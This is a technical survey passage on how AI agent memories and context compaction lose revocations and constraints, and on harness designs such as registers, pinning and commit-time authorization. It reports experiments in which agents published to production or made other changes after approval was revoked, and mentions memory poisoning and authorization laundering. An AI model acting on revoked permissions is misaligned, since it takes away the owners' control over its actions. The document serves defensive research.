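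To find contradictions, the guard reduces each text x to a set W(x) of content words and computes the overlap

c(x, y) = |W(x) ∩ W(y)| / min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|)

Two records conflict if c is at least 0.45 and their texts contain opposite terms from a fixed list, have no quantity in common, or have different numbers of negations.

This guard would catch a correction from 4,000 to 2,500 requests a second, because the two statements share their words but not their quantities. It would miss a retraction such as "the test team withdrew its load test", which shares no content words with "a server handles 4,000 requests a second". It could also flag a false conflict. Excluding numbers, "peak demand is 6,000 requests a second" shares two of its four content words with the server statement, so c = 0.5. Since the quantities also differ, the guard would withhold the older statement.

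With marks in place, the guard did as well as the store's own filter because both read the same field. It did better only after the plain-text input. On mem0 it prevented all unsafe actions, while the store's filter allowed them in 5 of 810 trials with the default setting and 24 with the other. On Zep the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315 of 810 trials, and on cognee and Graphiti unsafe actions rose slightly. The guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records across all the systems. If a withheld record is a prohibition, the guard itself could cause the forbidden action.

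When two records had no dates, an earlier version of the guard used their order in the search results to decide which was newer, although the results were sorted by relevance, not age. With one store that returned no dates, the guard withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, and unsafe actions rose from 0 to 100 per cent. The current version keeps both undated records and reports the conflict.

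### Decisions saved as new records

If an agent acts on a revoked policy and saves its decision, the decision becomes a new record that isn't marked as withdrawn. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by saving the unsafe decisions and then switching on the filter. Later agents still took the unsafe action in 72 to 83 per cent of runs. When the decisions went through Graphiti's normal text processing, which stored only 12 per cent of them, the rate was 8 to 13 per cent. The filter works on individual records, so the harness also needs to record which decisions depended on the policy, as a truth maintenance system does.

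Having a second agent review the first is a poor safeguard if both search the same memory. Without a filter, the reviewing agent chose the unsafe action in 96 per cent of the runs where the first agent had chosen it. With the filter on every search, neither agent chose it in any of 810 runs.

### Replacing facts by subject and relation

Most memory stores search by comparing embeddings, which are bad at distinguishing contradictions from restatements. In Yadav's sample of 98 pairs of statements, contradictions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the original statement, and restatements averaged 0.80. A contradiction can change a sentence less than rephrasing does, for example by replacing port 8000 with port 8080.

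Yadav's system, MemStrata, therefore converts statements into a subject, a relation and an object, such as (service, port, 8080). If a new statement has the same subject and relation as an active record but a different object, MemStrata marks the old record as no longer valid, links it to the new one and leaves the old one out of searches. It decides this by a fixed rule, without using a language model.

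Yadav tested MemStrata on changed function names, settings, software versions and interfaces, with 20 to 30 cases of each. MemStrata answered correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 20 to 47 per cent for ordinary retrieval. When the model couldn't decline to answer, it gave the outdated value in 15 to 40 per cent of cases with ordinary retrieval and in at most 3 per cent with MemStrata. These tests all used one model with 7 billion parameters and sentences in which only the value changed. On messier text, the share of statements that MemStrata could convert fell from about 97 to 44 per cent. Yadav considered that test set flawed and left it out of the main results, but the figure is close to Graphiti's four out of nine.

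The rule would work for turn 140 if the program converted both of the owner's messages into the same form, such as (production deployment, approval, not needed) and (production deployment, approval, required). It wouldn't work for turn 150, because a retraction contains no new object. The harness could save (server, capacity, unknown) to replace the figure of 4,000. But MemStrata treats the value that arrived last as current in these tests, so rereading the old report could still restore the figure.

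### Revoking a record after repeated failures

Sometimes nobody announces a change, and an agent finds out only when something that used to work fails. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory designed for this situation. Each record has a key that identifies its subject and is marked as a hypothesis, active or revoked. Searches return only active records. Revoked records go to an archive, and later evidence can make them active again.

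TEPA counts the observations that support a record (s) and those that conflict with it (f), and estimates its reliability as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It revokes the record if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if there are at least three recent observations and fewer than 34 per cent of them support the record.

In simulated tasks where the correct tool changed without notice, agents with TEPA succeeded 95 per cent of the time after the change. Agents with no memory succeeded 31 per cent of the time, and agents whose memory kept every record active succeeded only 21 per cent of the time. A repeat with real files gave nearly the same results. In both tests, a simple program rather than a language model chose the actions, and the memory had each record's exact key. Corrupting 20 per cent of the keys reduced TEPA's success rate to 78 per cent.

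Gathering evidence before revoking makes sense for tools, which can fail once by accident, but not for permissions. If a permission has ten supporting observations, q stays above 0.3 until the 25th conflict. The check on recent observations acts much sooner but still needs several observations. TEPA's 5 per cent failure rate means that two of the 40 tasks after each change failed, which for the release agent could mean two unauthorised deployments. The harness should apply an owner's revocation at once, however often the agent has used the permission.

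### Benchmarks of changed facts

Memory products have done badly on tests of changed facts. In MemoryAgentBench, models read a numbered list of statements, and later statements replace earlier ones. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites scores of 18 per cent for Mem0 and 7 per cent for Zep on the benchmark's simplest questions. On a short version of the same test, Zhou and colleagues got 89 per cent both with TEPA and with a memory that just kept the latest value for each key. The set-ups differ, so these scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that clearly stated changes don't require an elaborate mechanism. TEPA scored only 4 per cent on questions that require combining several facts.

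Changes that users mention only indirectly are harder. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 such scenarios for *STALE*. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. They tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best got 55.2 per cent right. Models often accepted a question's assumption that the old situation still held. The release agent could face the same problem if a colleague writes "deploy the new version as usual", since deploying without approval used to be usual.

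OpenAI reports better results for its own memory system. According to *Supersede* (2026), the system scored 75.1 per cent on the company's internal test of updating outdated information, up from 9.4 per cent in 2024. OpenAI hasn't published the test, so the kinds of change it covers are unclear.

All these benchmarks test cases closer to corrections than to retractions or revocations. Murshed explicitly excludes statements that withdraw an earlier one as wrong, so a product could score well on these benchmarks and still fail at turn 150.

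### Restoring an earlier version of the memory

Another approach is to restore the whole memory to an earlier state. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version control system for agent memory that saves a complete snapshot after every write. A user can ask in ordinary words to go back, for example to before a certain trip was mentioned. The system searches short descriptions of the versions, restores the best match and discards all later versions.

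Finding the right version is difficult. ChronoMem chose it in 20.5 per cent of requests on LoCoMo and in 33 or 39 per cent on MemoryAgentBench (the paper gives both figures). Even so, restoring a snapshot worked better than asking the model to ignore what came later. On LoCoMo, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36 out of 100 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones with a restored snapshot, and 19 with the full history and an instruction to ignore the later part.

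A rollback is the wrong way to withdraw a single statement. Suppose the test team withdraws the load test and someone restores the memory from turn 29, just before the team reported the result. This removes the figure and the plan for two servers, but it also removes the approval rule from turn 140, leaving the owner's permission from turn 12 with nothing that revokes it. A rollback works better when everything after a certain point is suspect, such as after an attacker plants false notes.

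Snapshots also make erasure harder. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, point out that restoring useful memory can conflict with a later request to erase something. As with any restored backup, the harness would have to reapply the later erasures and revocations before the agent uses the restored memory.

### Keeping withdrawn records out of the prompt

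There are good reasons to keep withdrawn records somewhere. Murshed advises against overwriting when the history matters, as in an audit, because a mistaken merge can't be undone. StaleBench includes an example of the damage from ERASE, a memory method that lets a model edit or delete stored facts when a new one arrives. When a smaller model made the decisions, ERASE deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention, and searches returned no version of 13 per cent of the test facts.

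There is also strong evidence against showing withdrawn records to the model. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. Two Qwen models answered all 74 questions correctly when given the current fact and three unrelated statements. When the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 87.8 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model. The outdated facts were often true in reality and the current ones invented, such as the claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models' general knowledge may explain part of the drop.

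Murshed's comparison avoids that problem by using real changes. Two versions of a memory always returned the same current fact first, but one also returned the outdated statements it had replaced. The outdated statements reduced correct answers from 98 to 33 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B and from 98 to 68 per cent for GLM-4.6. Showing the year of each statement closed the gap for Qwen and narrowed it to 1.5 points for GLM.

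Dates therefore make old records much less harmful, at least for simple facts, but the format of the history also matters. In *Ground Truth First*, models answered 72 of 81 questions correctly when they saw superseded values as separate dated entries, and 79 when the history was part of a prose note. For the deployment permission, such a note could read "approval was unnecessary from turn 12 to turn 140 and has been required since".

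The safest arrangement is to leave withdrawn records out of ordinary searches and give the agent a separate tool for questions about the past. Every agent that shares the memory, including reviewers and sub-agents, has to use the filtered search. For auditors, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends logging the identifiers of revoked entries at each consolidation, in a store the agent can't modify.

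If the agent uses the history tool to explain the plan for two servers and saves a note containing the load-test figure, the harness should mark that note as withdrawn too.

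## Keeping withdrawals in a register beside the summary

A memory store can mark a record as withdrawn because each record is a separate item. A summary is continuous text that a model rewrites at every compaction, so a revocation survives only if the model includes it each time. A harness can preserve some statements without relying on the model by keeping them out of the text that the summariser rewrites.

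### Better prompts, exact messages and masked tool output

The easiest remedy is to tell the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint, but more than 60 per cent of constraints still disappeared in the chat histories of Wang and colleagues. The instruction raised compliance from 55 to 66 per cent when gpt-oss-120b wrote the summaries and from 56 to 71 per cent when Qwen3 did. The test offers two actions, and a model that had never seen the constraint picked the compliant one 51 per cent of the time, so even with the instruction, compliance showed less than half of the possible gain over that baseline.

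Keeping the user's messages word for word prevents the summariser from dropping or rewording them. A community extension for Pi, the coding agent whose summary prompt OpenClaw uses, does this for user prompts and commands, and also recovers those it kept in the previous summary. The space needed depends on how much the user writes. Wang and colleagues' histories of about 100,000 tokens contained an average of 257 user messages in chats, nine in tool-use sessions and one in research sessions, so exact messages would take up little space for most agents that work with tools. The release agent would keep both the permission from turn 12 and the approval rule from turn 140, in the right order. But the model would have to work out again at every step which of them is in force, and a retraction that arrived in an email or a ticket would not be kept word for word, because it is not a user message.

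Masking old tool output also leaves the user's words unchanged, and it seems to reduce performance little, if at all. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared masking with model-written summaries for software engineering agents. Masking was consistently the cheapest option. Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8 per cent of tasks with masking and 53.8 per cent with summaries. With masking, Gemini 2.5 Flash did five points better than with summaries when its thinking mode was on, and 0.4 points worse when it was off.

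*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* takes this result as a sign that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes constraint loss. The result is weak evidence for this because the comparison measured solved tasks, not surviving constraints. It does show that a developer can often delay summarising without making the agent worse at its tasks. Masking can't replace summaries entirely, because the conversation itself keeps growing.

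### A second model that reads the user's messages

Wang and colleagues' own remedy is an extractor, a small model that looks for lasting constraints while the conversation is still going on. They used Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, without any extra training. It works in four steps:

1. After each user message, the harness gives the extractor that message, the assistant's previous message and the list of constraints found so far. The assistant's message only helps to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward".
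2. The extractor judges whether each instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. It leaves out unclear cases, instructions for the current task, one-off corrections and background facts.
3. It returns each new constraint as one sentence, with the user's words that support it. The harness adds the sentence to the list unless the list already contains an equivalent.
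4. At compaction, the harness places the list after the summary. The summariser never rewrites it.

The table compares this with the summaries alone, averaged over the compaction methods.

| Histories | Retention, summary alone | Retention, extractor's list | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance, summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
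| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Adding the exact constraint after the summary by hand gave compliance of 94 to 98 per cent, so the extractor's list was nearly as good as a perfect one. The extractor was also fast, reading the user messages in a 100,000-token history in 0.03 seconds for research sessions and about 13 seconds for chats, or roughly 0.05 seconds a message.

The extractor did worst on constraints about actions, the category that includes approval rules. It caught 88 per cent of these on average and 83 per cent in chats, compared with 97 per cent of preferences. Wang and colleagues don't report how many ordinary requests it mistook for lasting constraints. Such errors would lengthen the list and could make the agent keep following instructions that the user meant to apply only once.

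### Pinning

Chen proposes a similar method called constraint pinning. The harness copies the rules into a buffer that compaction can't change and inserts them word for word after every compaction. It also checks that the new context still implies each rule. None of the seven models broke a rule with pinning, whereas the average violation rate after ordinary compaction was 30 per cent. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5 per cent of a 10,000-token history. There were still no violations when Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 others.

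Keeping a rule always in view could make an agent refuse too much. To check this, Chen tested seven actions that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something below the spending limit. Agents completed these actions 99 per cent of the time with the rule pinned and 90 per cent of the time with the rule in the full, uncompressed history. Pinning evidently didn't make these agents refuse more, and a short, clear rule may have helped them identify what was allowed.

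Putting the rule in the system prompt worked equally well, but only the operator can write to the system prompt. A user's instruction has to reach the buffer some other way. Chen limits the method to rules that the harness can extract as a quotable sentence.

### Sorting a text by type before compressing it

To protect rules during compaction, Zerhoudi and colleagues first classify every line of an agent's knowledge as a constraint, procedure, belief, preference or episodic item (a past event). Three programs they call typed operators then treat each type differently.

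- TypeCompact keeps constraints and procedures exactly, compresses beliefs and preferences, and reduces episodic items to placeholders.
- TypeDecompose splits a topic that is too large to compact safely. It copies each constraint into every part that contains something the constraint applies to.
- TypeRetrieve searches external storage and returns the constraints that apply to a query ahead of other results.

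TypeCompact needs enough room for everything it must keep exactly. The minimum safe budget is

B_min = total length of all constraints and procedures

If the budget is at least B_min, the program keeps every line that the classifier labelled as a constraint. If the budget is smaller, the program reports that the result is unsafe. A further check restores any constraints missing from the output.

The arguments Zerhoudi and colleagues give for this, which they call proofs, are short and follow almost directly from the design. A program that copies all the labelled lines can't lose one while there is room, whereas a method that treats all lines alike can lose a constraint because it doesn't distinguish constraints from other lines. The same reasoning covers the other two operators. The proofs don't establish that the classifier labels lines correctly, that the agent obeys the rules, or that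 the rules are still in force.

In tests on agents' instruction files, TypeCompact kept all the labelled constraints when it halved the text and 80 per cent when it cut the text to a tenth. After five rounds of halving, it had kept 96 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had kept 10 per cent. The recommended classifier finds about 93 per cent of constraints, so these figures somewhat understate the real losses.

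### When the rules themselves don't fit

A harness that protects its rules can still run out of room for them. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this case with a design called ControlCapsule, which appears in Chen's paper as SafeContext. ControlCapsule keeps rules in a registry outside the conversation. Each entry has an identifier, an issuer, a scope and a priority, and states who may do what to which object under which condition. Before each call to the model, a program selects the rules that could apply to the available tools and measures their length. If they exceed the space reserved for them, the harness stops. Otherwise, it inserts them and compresses the rest of the context around them.

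Santos-Grueiro compared several versions in 48 cases where rules competed for space:

| What the harness inserts | Ran with all applicable rules | Ran with some missing | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rule, no check | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Every rule, after checking that they fit | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Applicable rules, no check | 23 | 25 | 0 |
| Applicable rules, after checking that they fit | 23 | 0 | 25 |
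| ControlCapsule, compact version | 21 | 0 | 27 |

Checking the length was enough to prevent silent omissions. Exact copies of the applicable rules did slightly better than ControlCapsule, the fuller design, so Santos-Grueiro claims no measured advantage for it. Inserting every rule stopped the harness even in the 23 cases where the applicable rules alone would have fitted. Inserting rules that a user has lifted would waste space in the same way.

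The table counts only what reached the prompt and doesn't measure what agents did. In a separate test of 90 runs, the context had lost or damaged a rule in 20, yet no model proposed a forbidden action. This may be because every tool description still contained a hint of the rule.

### Rules that the user has since lifted

These methods are good at keeping statements, but their descriptions include little or nothing about removing them. According to Wang and colleagues' paper, the extractor's list only grows. Two of the 15 constraints in their test are opposites. One forbids asking for confirmation before running commands, and the other requires showing each command and waiting for approval. Each history contained only one constraint, so the two never appeared together. In a real session, a user could give the first and later the second, and the list would contain both.

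Removing duplicates can leave a withdrawal out of the register. Suppose the owner of the web service requires approval for deployments at turn 5, lifts the requirement at turn 12 and imposes it again at turn 140. The extractor leaves out the message at turn 140 because it repeats the entry from turn 5. The permission from turn 12 is then the last entry in the register, and an agent that treats the last entry as current will deploy without asking.

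The extractor would probably skip the retraction at turn 150, because it excludes background facts. Excluding them makes sense for a list of constraints, but the agent still needs a record that it can't rely on the load test.

Pinning could preserve a permission the owner has revoked. If the harness pins the grant from turn 12 as an exception to a general rule, it will reinsert the grant after every later compaction. A summary that correctly leaves the grant out would fail the check, because it no longer implies everything in the buffer. TypeCompact's check has the same weakness with a constraint the user has lifted, since it treats the missing line as an error and restores it.

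Typed compaction may also lose retractions. A classifier may label "The test team withdrew the load test" as episodic because it describes a past event, and TypeCompact reduces episodic content most. But the recommended classifier should handle permissions well, because it labels a line as a constraint if deleting the line could make some action unsafe. Deleting "ask before every deployment" could make a deployment unsafe, so that rule would stay exact, but the old permission, "may deploy without asking", would get no special protection because deleting it only leads to more questions.

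### A register for the release agent

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a record of what a user has authorised, with operations for revising and revoking entries. Suppose a user books flights for two passengers and then changes the second passenger's date. The revision creates a new version of that entry. The flight already chosen for the second passenger depended on the old version, so it is no longer valid, but everything about the first passenger remains valid. The method applies truth maintenance to permissions. In tests with three models on airline and retail work, it made agents' actions safer and helped them complete more tasks. A developer must write the rules that describe each tool and its conditions.

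The release agent can manage with a simpler register, a table that the harness maintains outside the conversation. By turn 200 it has three entries:

| Identifier | Kind | Scope | Who may withdraw it | Supersedes | Source turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Grant | Deploy to production without asking | Service owner | Nothing | 12 |
| C1 | Standing constraint | Get the owner's approval before every production deployment | Service owner | G1 | 140 |
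| R1 | Retraction | Load test giving 4,000 requests a second per server | Test team | Report from turn 30 | 150 |

The register leaves out ordinary facts because there would be too many to list. The load test gets an entry only when the test team withdraws it. The fourth column lists roles, so a new owner can lift the old owner's rules.

Each entry also has a status, either in force or ended. The next table shows how the statuses change and what text the harness gives the model.

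| Turn | In force | Ended | Text the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | G1 | None | "Since turn 12: you may deploy to production without asking." |
| 140 | C1 | G1 | "Since turn 140: get the owner's approval before every deployment to production." |
| 150 | C1, R1 | G1 | The line from turn 140, and "Since turn 150: server capacity is unknown. Don't use the load test reported at turn 30, or conclusions that rest on it alone." |
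| 200 | C1, R1 | G1 | The same two lines, after the new summary |

When a message arrives, a small model compares it with the entries in force and can propose adding, ending or replacing an entry. This would be a modest change to Wang and colleagues' extractor, which already receives the list of entries but uses it only to avoid duplicates. A program then uses the account the message came from to check whether the sender may make the change. If so, the program updates the register, which stays the same when the conversation is compacted at turn 200.

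The text for the model states the current rule and leaves out the old permission and the figure of 4,000. The harness keeps both in the register for as long as an old copy could return, so it can recognise G1 if a sub-agent later passes on the permission from turn 12.

The text should stay near the end of the prompt, where gpt-oss-120b followed constraints almost perfectly. New messages would push it away from the end, so before each call the harness can move it to just after the latest message. The two lines are about 50 tokens, so repeating them adds little to each prompt.

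The "supersedes" column helps when the owner takes back a withdrawal. If the owner writes "forget what I said about approvals" at turn 170, the register shows that C1 replaced G1, even if compaction has removed turn 12 from the context. The harness can then prompt the owner with "Should I go back to deploying without asking?" If the owner agrees, the harness creates a new grant, G2, dated turn 170. Reviving G1 under its old date would make it look older than the rule it overrides.

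A partial withdrawal works similarly. If the owner wants to approve only changes to the payment system, the harness ends G1 and adds a grant that covers everything else.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends keeping current approvals in a separate store that the agent can't modify, because rolling a session back to an earlier state also removes part of its history. The register needs the same protection, or a rollback could bring back the permission to deploy.

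### Missed and misread withdrawals

The register is only as good as the model that reads the messages. Suppose this model catches grants and revocations each with probability 0.88, the extractor's average for constraints about actions, and that the two are independent. Suppose also that the agent follows the register alone. If it asks by default, it deploys wrongly when the register has the grant but not the revocation:

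0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.11

With a register, an agent that takes silence as permission deploys wrongly in 12 per cent of cases, however often the harness compacts the conversation. This is a clear gain for that agent, because without a register its risk grows with every summary. An agent that asks by default gains less, because repeated summaries eventually lose the grant as well as the revocation, and the agent then asks anyway. If the register records a grant but misses its revocation, the error can persist indefinitely.

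The harness should therefore require more certainty to record a grant than to record a withdrawal. Wang and colleagues' extractor leaves out anything unclear. That is the right policy for a possible grant, such as "you don't need to ask me every time", but it could miss a withdrawal, such as "maybe hold off on deployments". The harness could instead suspend the deployment permission and ask the owner what they meant.

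The harness could also reread the user's messages just before each compaction, looking only for withdrawals. If each of the two readings independently missed 12 per cent of withdrawals, together they would miss 0.12², or about 1.4 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because both readings are likely to miss a withdrawal that is worded unclearly.

The harness can also send the owner a message about each change, such as "Approval is now required for every deployment. Your permission from turn 12 has ended." The owner can then correct a misreading at once, and may notice if no message follows a revocation.

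### Implicit rules, conflicts and growth

Some withdrawals don't state a rule that can be quoted. After an outage, the owner might write, "I want to see everything before it goes out." A colleague would understand that the agent can no longer deploy on its own, but an extractor that looks for explicit instructions may miss this.

Zerhoudi and colleagues measured a similar effect by writing 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms and asking GPT-5.4-mini to name the type of each line. It recognised all the commands but only 62 per cent of the plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". When they instead asked how unsafe things could become without the line, it recognised 90 per cent of the plain statements, but its score on the other three forms fell from 100 per cent to between 90 and 96. An extractor could similarly check whether the agent might do something the sender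 wouldn't want if a message disappeared. This won't help with preferences the owner has never put into words, such as a habit of rejecting every Friday release.

Two entries in force may contradict each other because the small model failed to detect that one replaces the other. If the messages don't settle which one prevails, the harness should apply the stricter entry and ask the owner. Anyone who can add text to an agent's input can falsely claim that a rule has been lifted, so the harness should accept withdrawals only through a trusted channel.

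The summary can also contradict the register. If it still includes permission to deploy without asking, the model receives both versions and may follow the outdated one. Wang and colleagues' inbox agent sometimes deleted emails even after the user had repeated the rule. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes that a model check each new summary for the pinned constraints, and that the harness block or repair the summary if any are missing. The check should also look for entries that the register marks as ended but the summary presents as current.

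The register's growth matters mostly because its entries take up space in the prompt. Ended grants and constraints are left out of the prompt, and Santos-Grueiro's selection by available tools can further reduce the number of entries shown. That selection suits rules about actions better than retractions, because a withdrawn fact may affect decisions that involve many tools or none. The harness could show R1 whenever the agent plans capacity or opens the old report, but it would have to recognise those occasions. If the entries that must appear no longer fit, the harness should stop and ask the owner to combine or end some of them. It should not have a model summarise the register, because that could lose withdrawals in the same way as before.

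## Checking permissions at the moment of action

A register makes it more likely that the agent sees a revocation, but the agent still has to follow it. A stricter arrangement enforces revocations without relying on the agent. The service that carries out deployments looks up the owner's current grant whenever a request arrives, and refuses the request if there is none. Even if the release agent forgets turn 140 and its summary still lists the permission from turn 12, the worst result is a refused request.

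With such a check, the risk of a wrong deployment depends on whether the revocation reached the service's records, and no longer on whether the grant and the revocation survive in the summary. If the owner revokes the permission with a switch in the deployment system, no language model has to interpret anything, but if the owner types the revocation into the chat, a model still has to record it, as with the register, and may miss it.

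The service has to consult the owner's records, not the agent's memory. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) points out that a program makes an unauthorised action look legitimate when it faithfully follows a memory containing a false permission. A handoff can mislead a reviewing model in the same way if it keeps the claim that an action is authorised but drops the warning that nobody has verified it, as *Silence Is Endorsement* describes. Telling the reviewing models to reject unverified claims did not reliably fix this, because some still accepted them and others rejected legitimate requests.

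### Why facts are harder to check

A permission exists because someone with authority gave it, so a service with an up-to-date record of what that person allows can check the permission when the agent tries to act. Facts are harder to check this way. A server's capacity doesn't depend on what any record says, and the agent can use the figure in many calculations that no service has access to. For example, when an agent orders two servers, a service can check whether the order is allowed, but not whether two servers are enough.

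Some facts do have an authoritative record that a service can check, such as the current version of a file or the price of a flight. The company could treat load tests the same way. The test team would keep a list of valid results, and the agent would have to cite one with every server order. An order citing the withdrawn test would then fail. But the agent has to know that its plan came from that test, and it loses that information if its summary contains only "two servers are enough".

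Even if the memory records its sources, the agent has to decide which ones to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested this with six memories and a limited number of checks. One memory stated a constraint that a later record had withdrawn, and models often relied on that constraint without checking it. Better rules for choosing which memories to check restored accurate decisions.

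Checks on actions also don't correct the agent's reasoning. Ding and colleagues note that systems that enforce permissions do little to address the memory that leads an agent to choose an action. An agent with valid permission to order servers can still order the wrong number if it relies on a withdrawn figure.

### The gap between reading an approval and acting on it

Suppose the release agent asks the approval system at turn 139 whether it may deploy, and the answer is yes. While the agent builds the new version, the owner revokes the permission. The agent then deploys, relying on an answer that is no longer correct. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Asking again just before deploying shortens the gap but doesn't close it. The service has to check the permission and make the change in one indivisible step, so that the owner can't revoke the permission in between.

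In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls checking permissions at the moment of action "commit-time authorization". The paper collects 17 published security advisories about Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval didn't cover what the product then did. In five, something had changed since the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the user hadn't approved, such as running a command with arguments it hadn't displayed. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common the fault is across products.

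Under commit-time authorization, the service acts only if it has a complete justification for the exact action:

- The grant is in force and covers this action.
- The facts that the approval depended on, such as the version of the code, haven't changed.
- Any steps that had to come first, such as a review, are finished.
- The request matches the approved action, including its target and content.
- Nobody has cancelled the task or branch of work that the request comes from.

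All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the owner approves a change to version 7 of a configuration file. After the file is updated to version 8, the owner approves the change for that version too, then revokes the second approval. A program that checks the conditions separately will find a live approval (the first) and an approval for the current version (the second), so it will make the change even though no live approval covers version 8. If J stands for an approval and i for a condition, the program checks ∀i ∃J (each condition holds for some approval) when it should check ∃J ∀i (some approval meets every condition).

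### Withdrawing approval during a task

Santos-Grueiro also tested what agents do when their authority changes partway through a task. Five models each worked on 18 tasks that involved lasting changes made through simulated services. The system prompt told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, a script withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. In different versions of the test, the agent got no signal, received a factual notice with the result of its preparation, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table gives the runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change when the service itself didn't check authorisation.

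| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked some of the requests. The first column partly reflects the experiment's design, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to find out about the change. In the other 14, an ordinary lookup would have revealed it, but every model still made unauthorised changes in more than half of those runs.

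The notice worked very well for the three strongest models. This is good evidence that showing the agent a revocation helps, but weaker evidence that including it in a summary would, because the notice arrived uncompressed just before the action. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the change together with the preparation, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while the others did so in at most half. Telling a model to "check that you still have permission" is therefore a poor substitute for having the service check.

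When the service did check permissions, no unauthorised change went through. That follows from the design, because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule.

In a second test, which closely resembles the release agent's situation, agents fixed a bug in a software library, tested the fix and published it. The script silently revoked the approval for production after the agent had read it. Without a check on the grant, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs. With the check, they published to a staging area in 11 runs, following the release instructions for a lost approval, and stopped in the other. All their code passed its tests, including the code they published without authority, so a developer who looked only at test results would have missed the unauthorized releases. The official scorer of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, likewise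 gave full credit to changes that agents made after a revocation.

The check is harder if one system holds the approvals and another makes the changes, because the two can't act in one indivisible step. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval system issues a reservation that is valid for one exact action, works only once and soon expires. If the owner then revokes the permission, the agent can still use the reservation until it expires. A reservation that lasts τ seconds can take effect at most τ + 2ε seconds after issue, where ε is the largest error in either system's clock. The reservation period can be short, since at least 99.69 per cent of requests finished within 300 milliseconds in tests with 16 simultaneous requests for different targets.

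### Revoking a grant that others are using

By turn 140 the release agent may have passed its permission to a sub-agent, queued a deployment and scheduled another for the night. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs that work has stopped are not enough. A service can acknowledge a cancellation while the work continues. The agent's own process can end while a remote job keeps running. The owner can revoke the agent's access token, but a queue that has already accepted the job may never check the token again.

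Zhu and Wang use the term quiescence for the state in which all activity under a revoked grant has really stopped. It doesn't require the whole system to be idle. It requires that no service can accept another action under the old grant, and that somebody has accounted for everything that services accepted earlier. Their procedure has three main parts:

1. The system that issues permissions retires the grant, so nobody can pass it on or extend it.
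2. Each service that could carry out an action sets up a fence, a rule that rejects any later request under the old grant.
3. The services report what they accepted before their fences went up and what is still open, and a program matches every message one service sent with what became of it at the other end.

The matching matters because two services can both correctly report that they have no work left while a message is still travelling between them. If a service can't set up a fence or report what it has accepted, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't change it to a yes.

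A sub-agent whose permission has been revoked may still hold a grant from the owner of a second service. If that grant is sufficient on its own, the sub-agent may continue, but only after the system explicitly moves the remaining work to that grant. If the work needs both grants, the sub-agent must stop that work. These rules let valid work continue while preventing the sub-agent from using the revoked permission.

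In a small test, Zhu and Wang let a scheduled action arrive late. The service accepted it in both runs where the controller had only cancelled the task, and in the run where the controller had retired the grant but set up no fence. It rejected the action in all four runs with a fence, including one after a restart. The test shows that the fence is what stops late actions, but it ran locally without any outside provider, so it doesn't show that existing queues and cloud services can supply one.

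No procedure can undo what a service has already done. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that what a revocation can still prevent depends on how far the operation has got. For a deployment, the stages look like this:

| When the owner revokes, the deployment is | What the revocation can do |
|---|---|
| Only planned | The service refuses the request |
| In a queue or with a sub-agent | The fence stops it when it reaches the service |
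| Sent, but with no answer yet | It blocks a second attempt; someone must ask the service whether the first went through |
| Live | Nothing; restoring the old version is a new action that needs its own permission |

Sharing information is the hardest action to undo. If the new version has sent customer data to another company, the owner can stop further transfers but can't take the data back.

### Claims that lose the limits on their use

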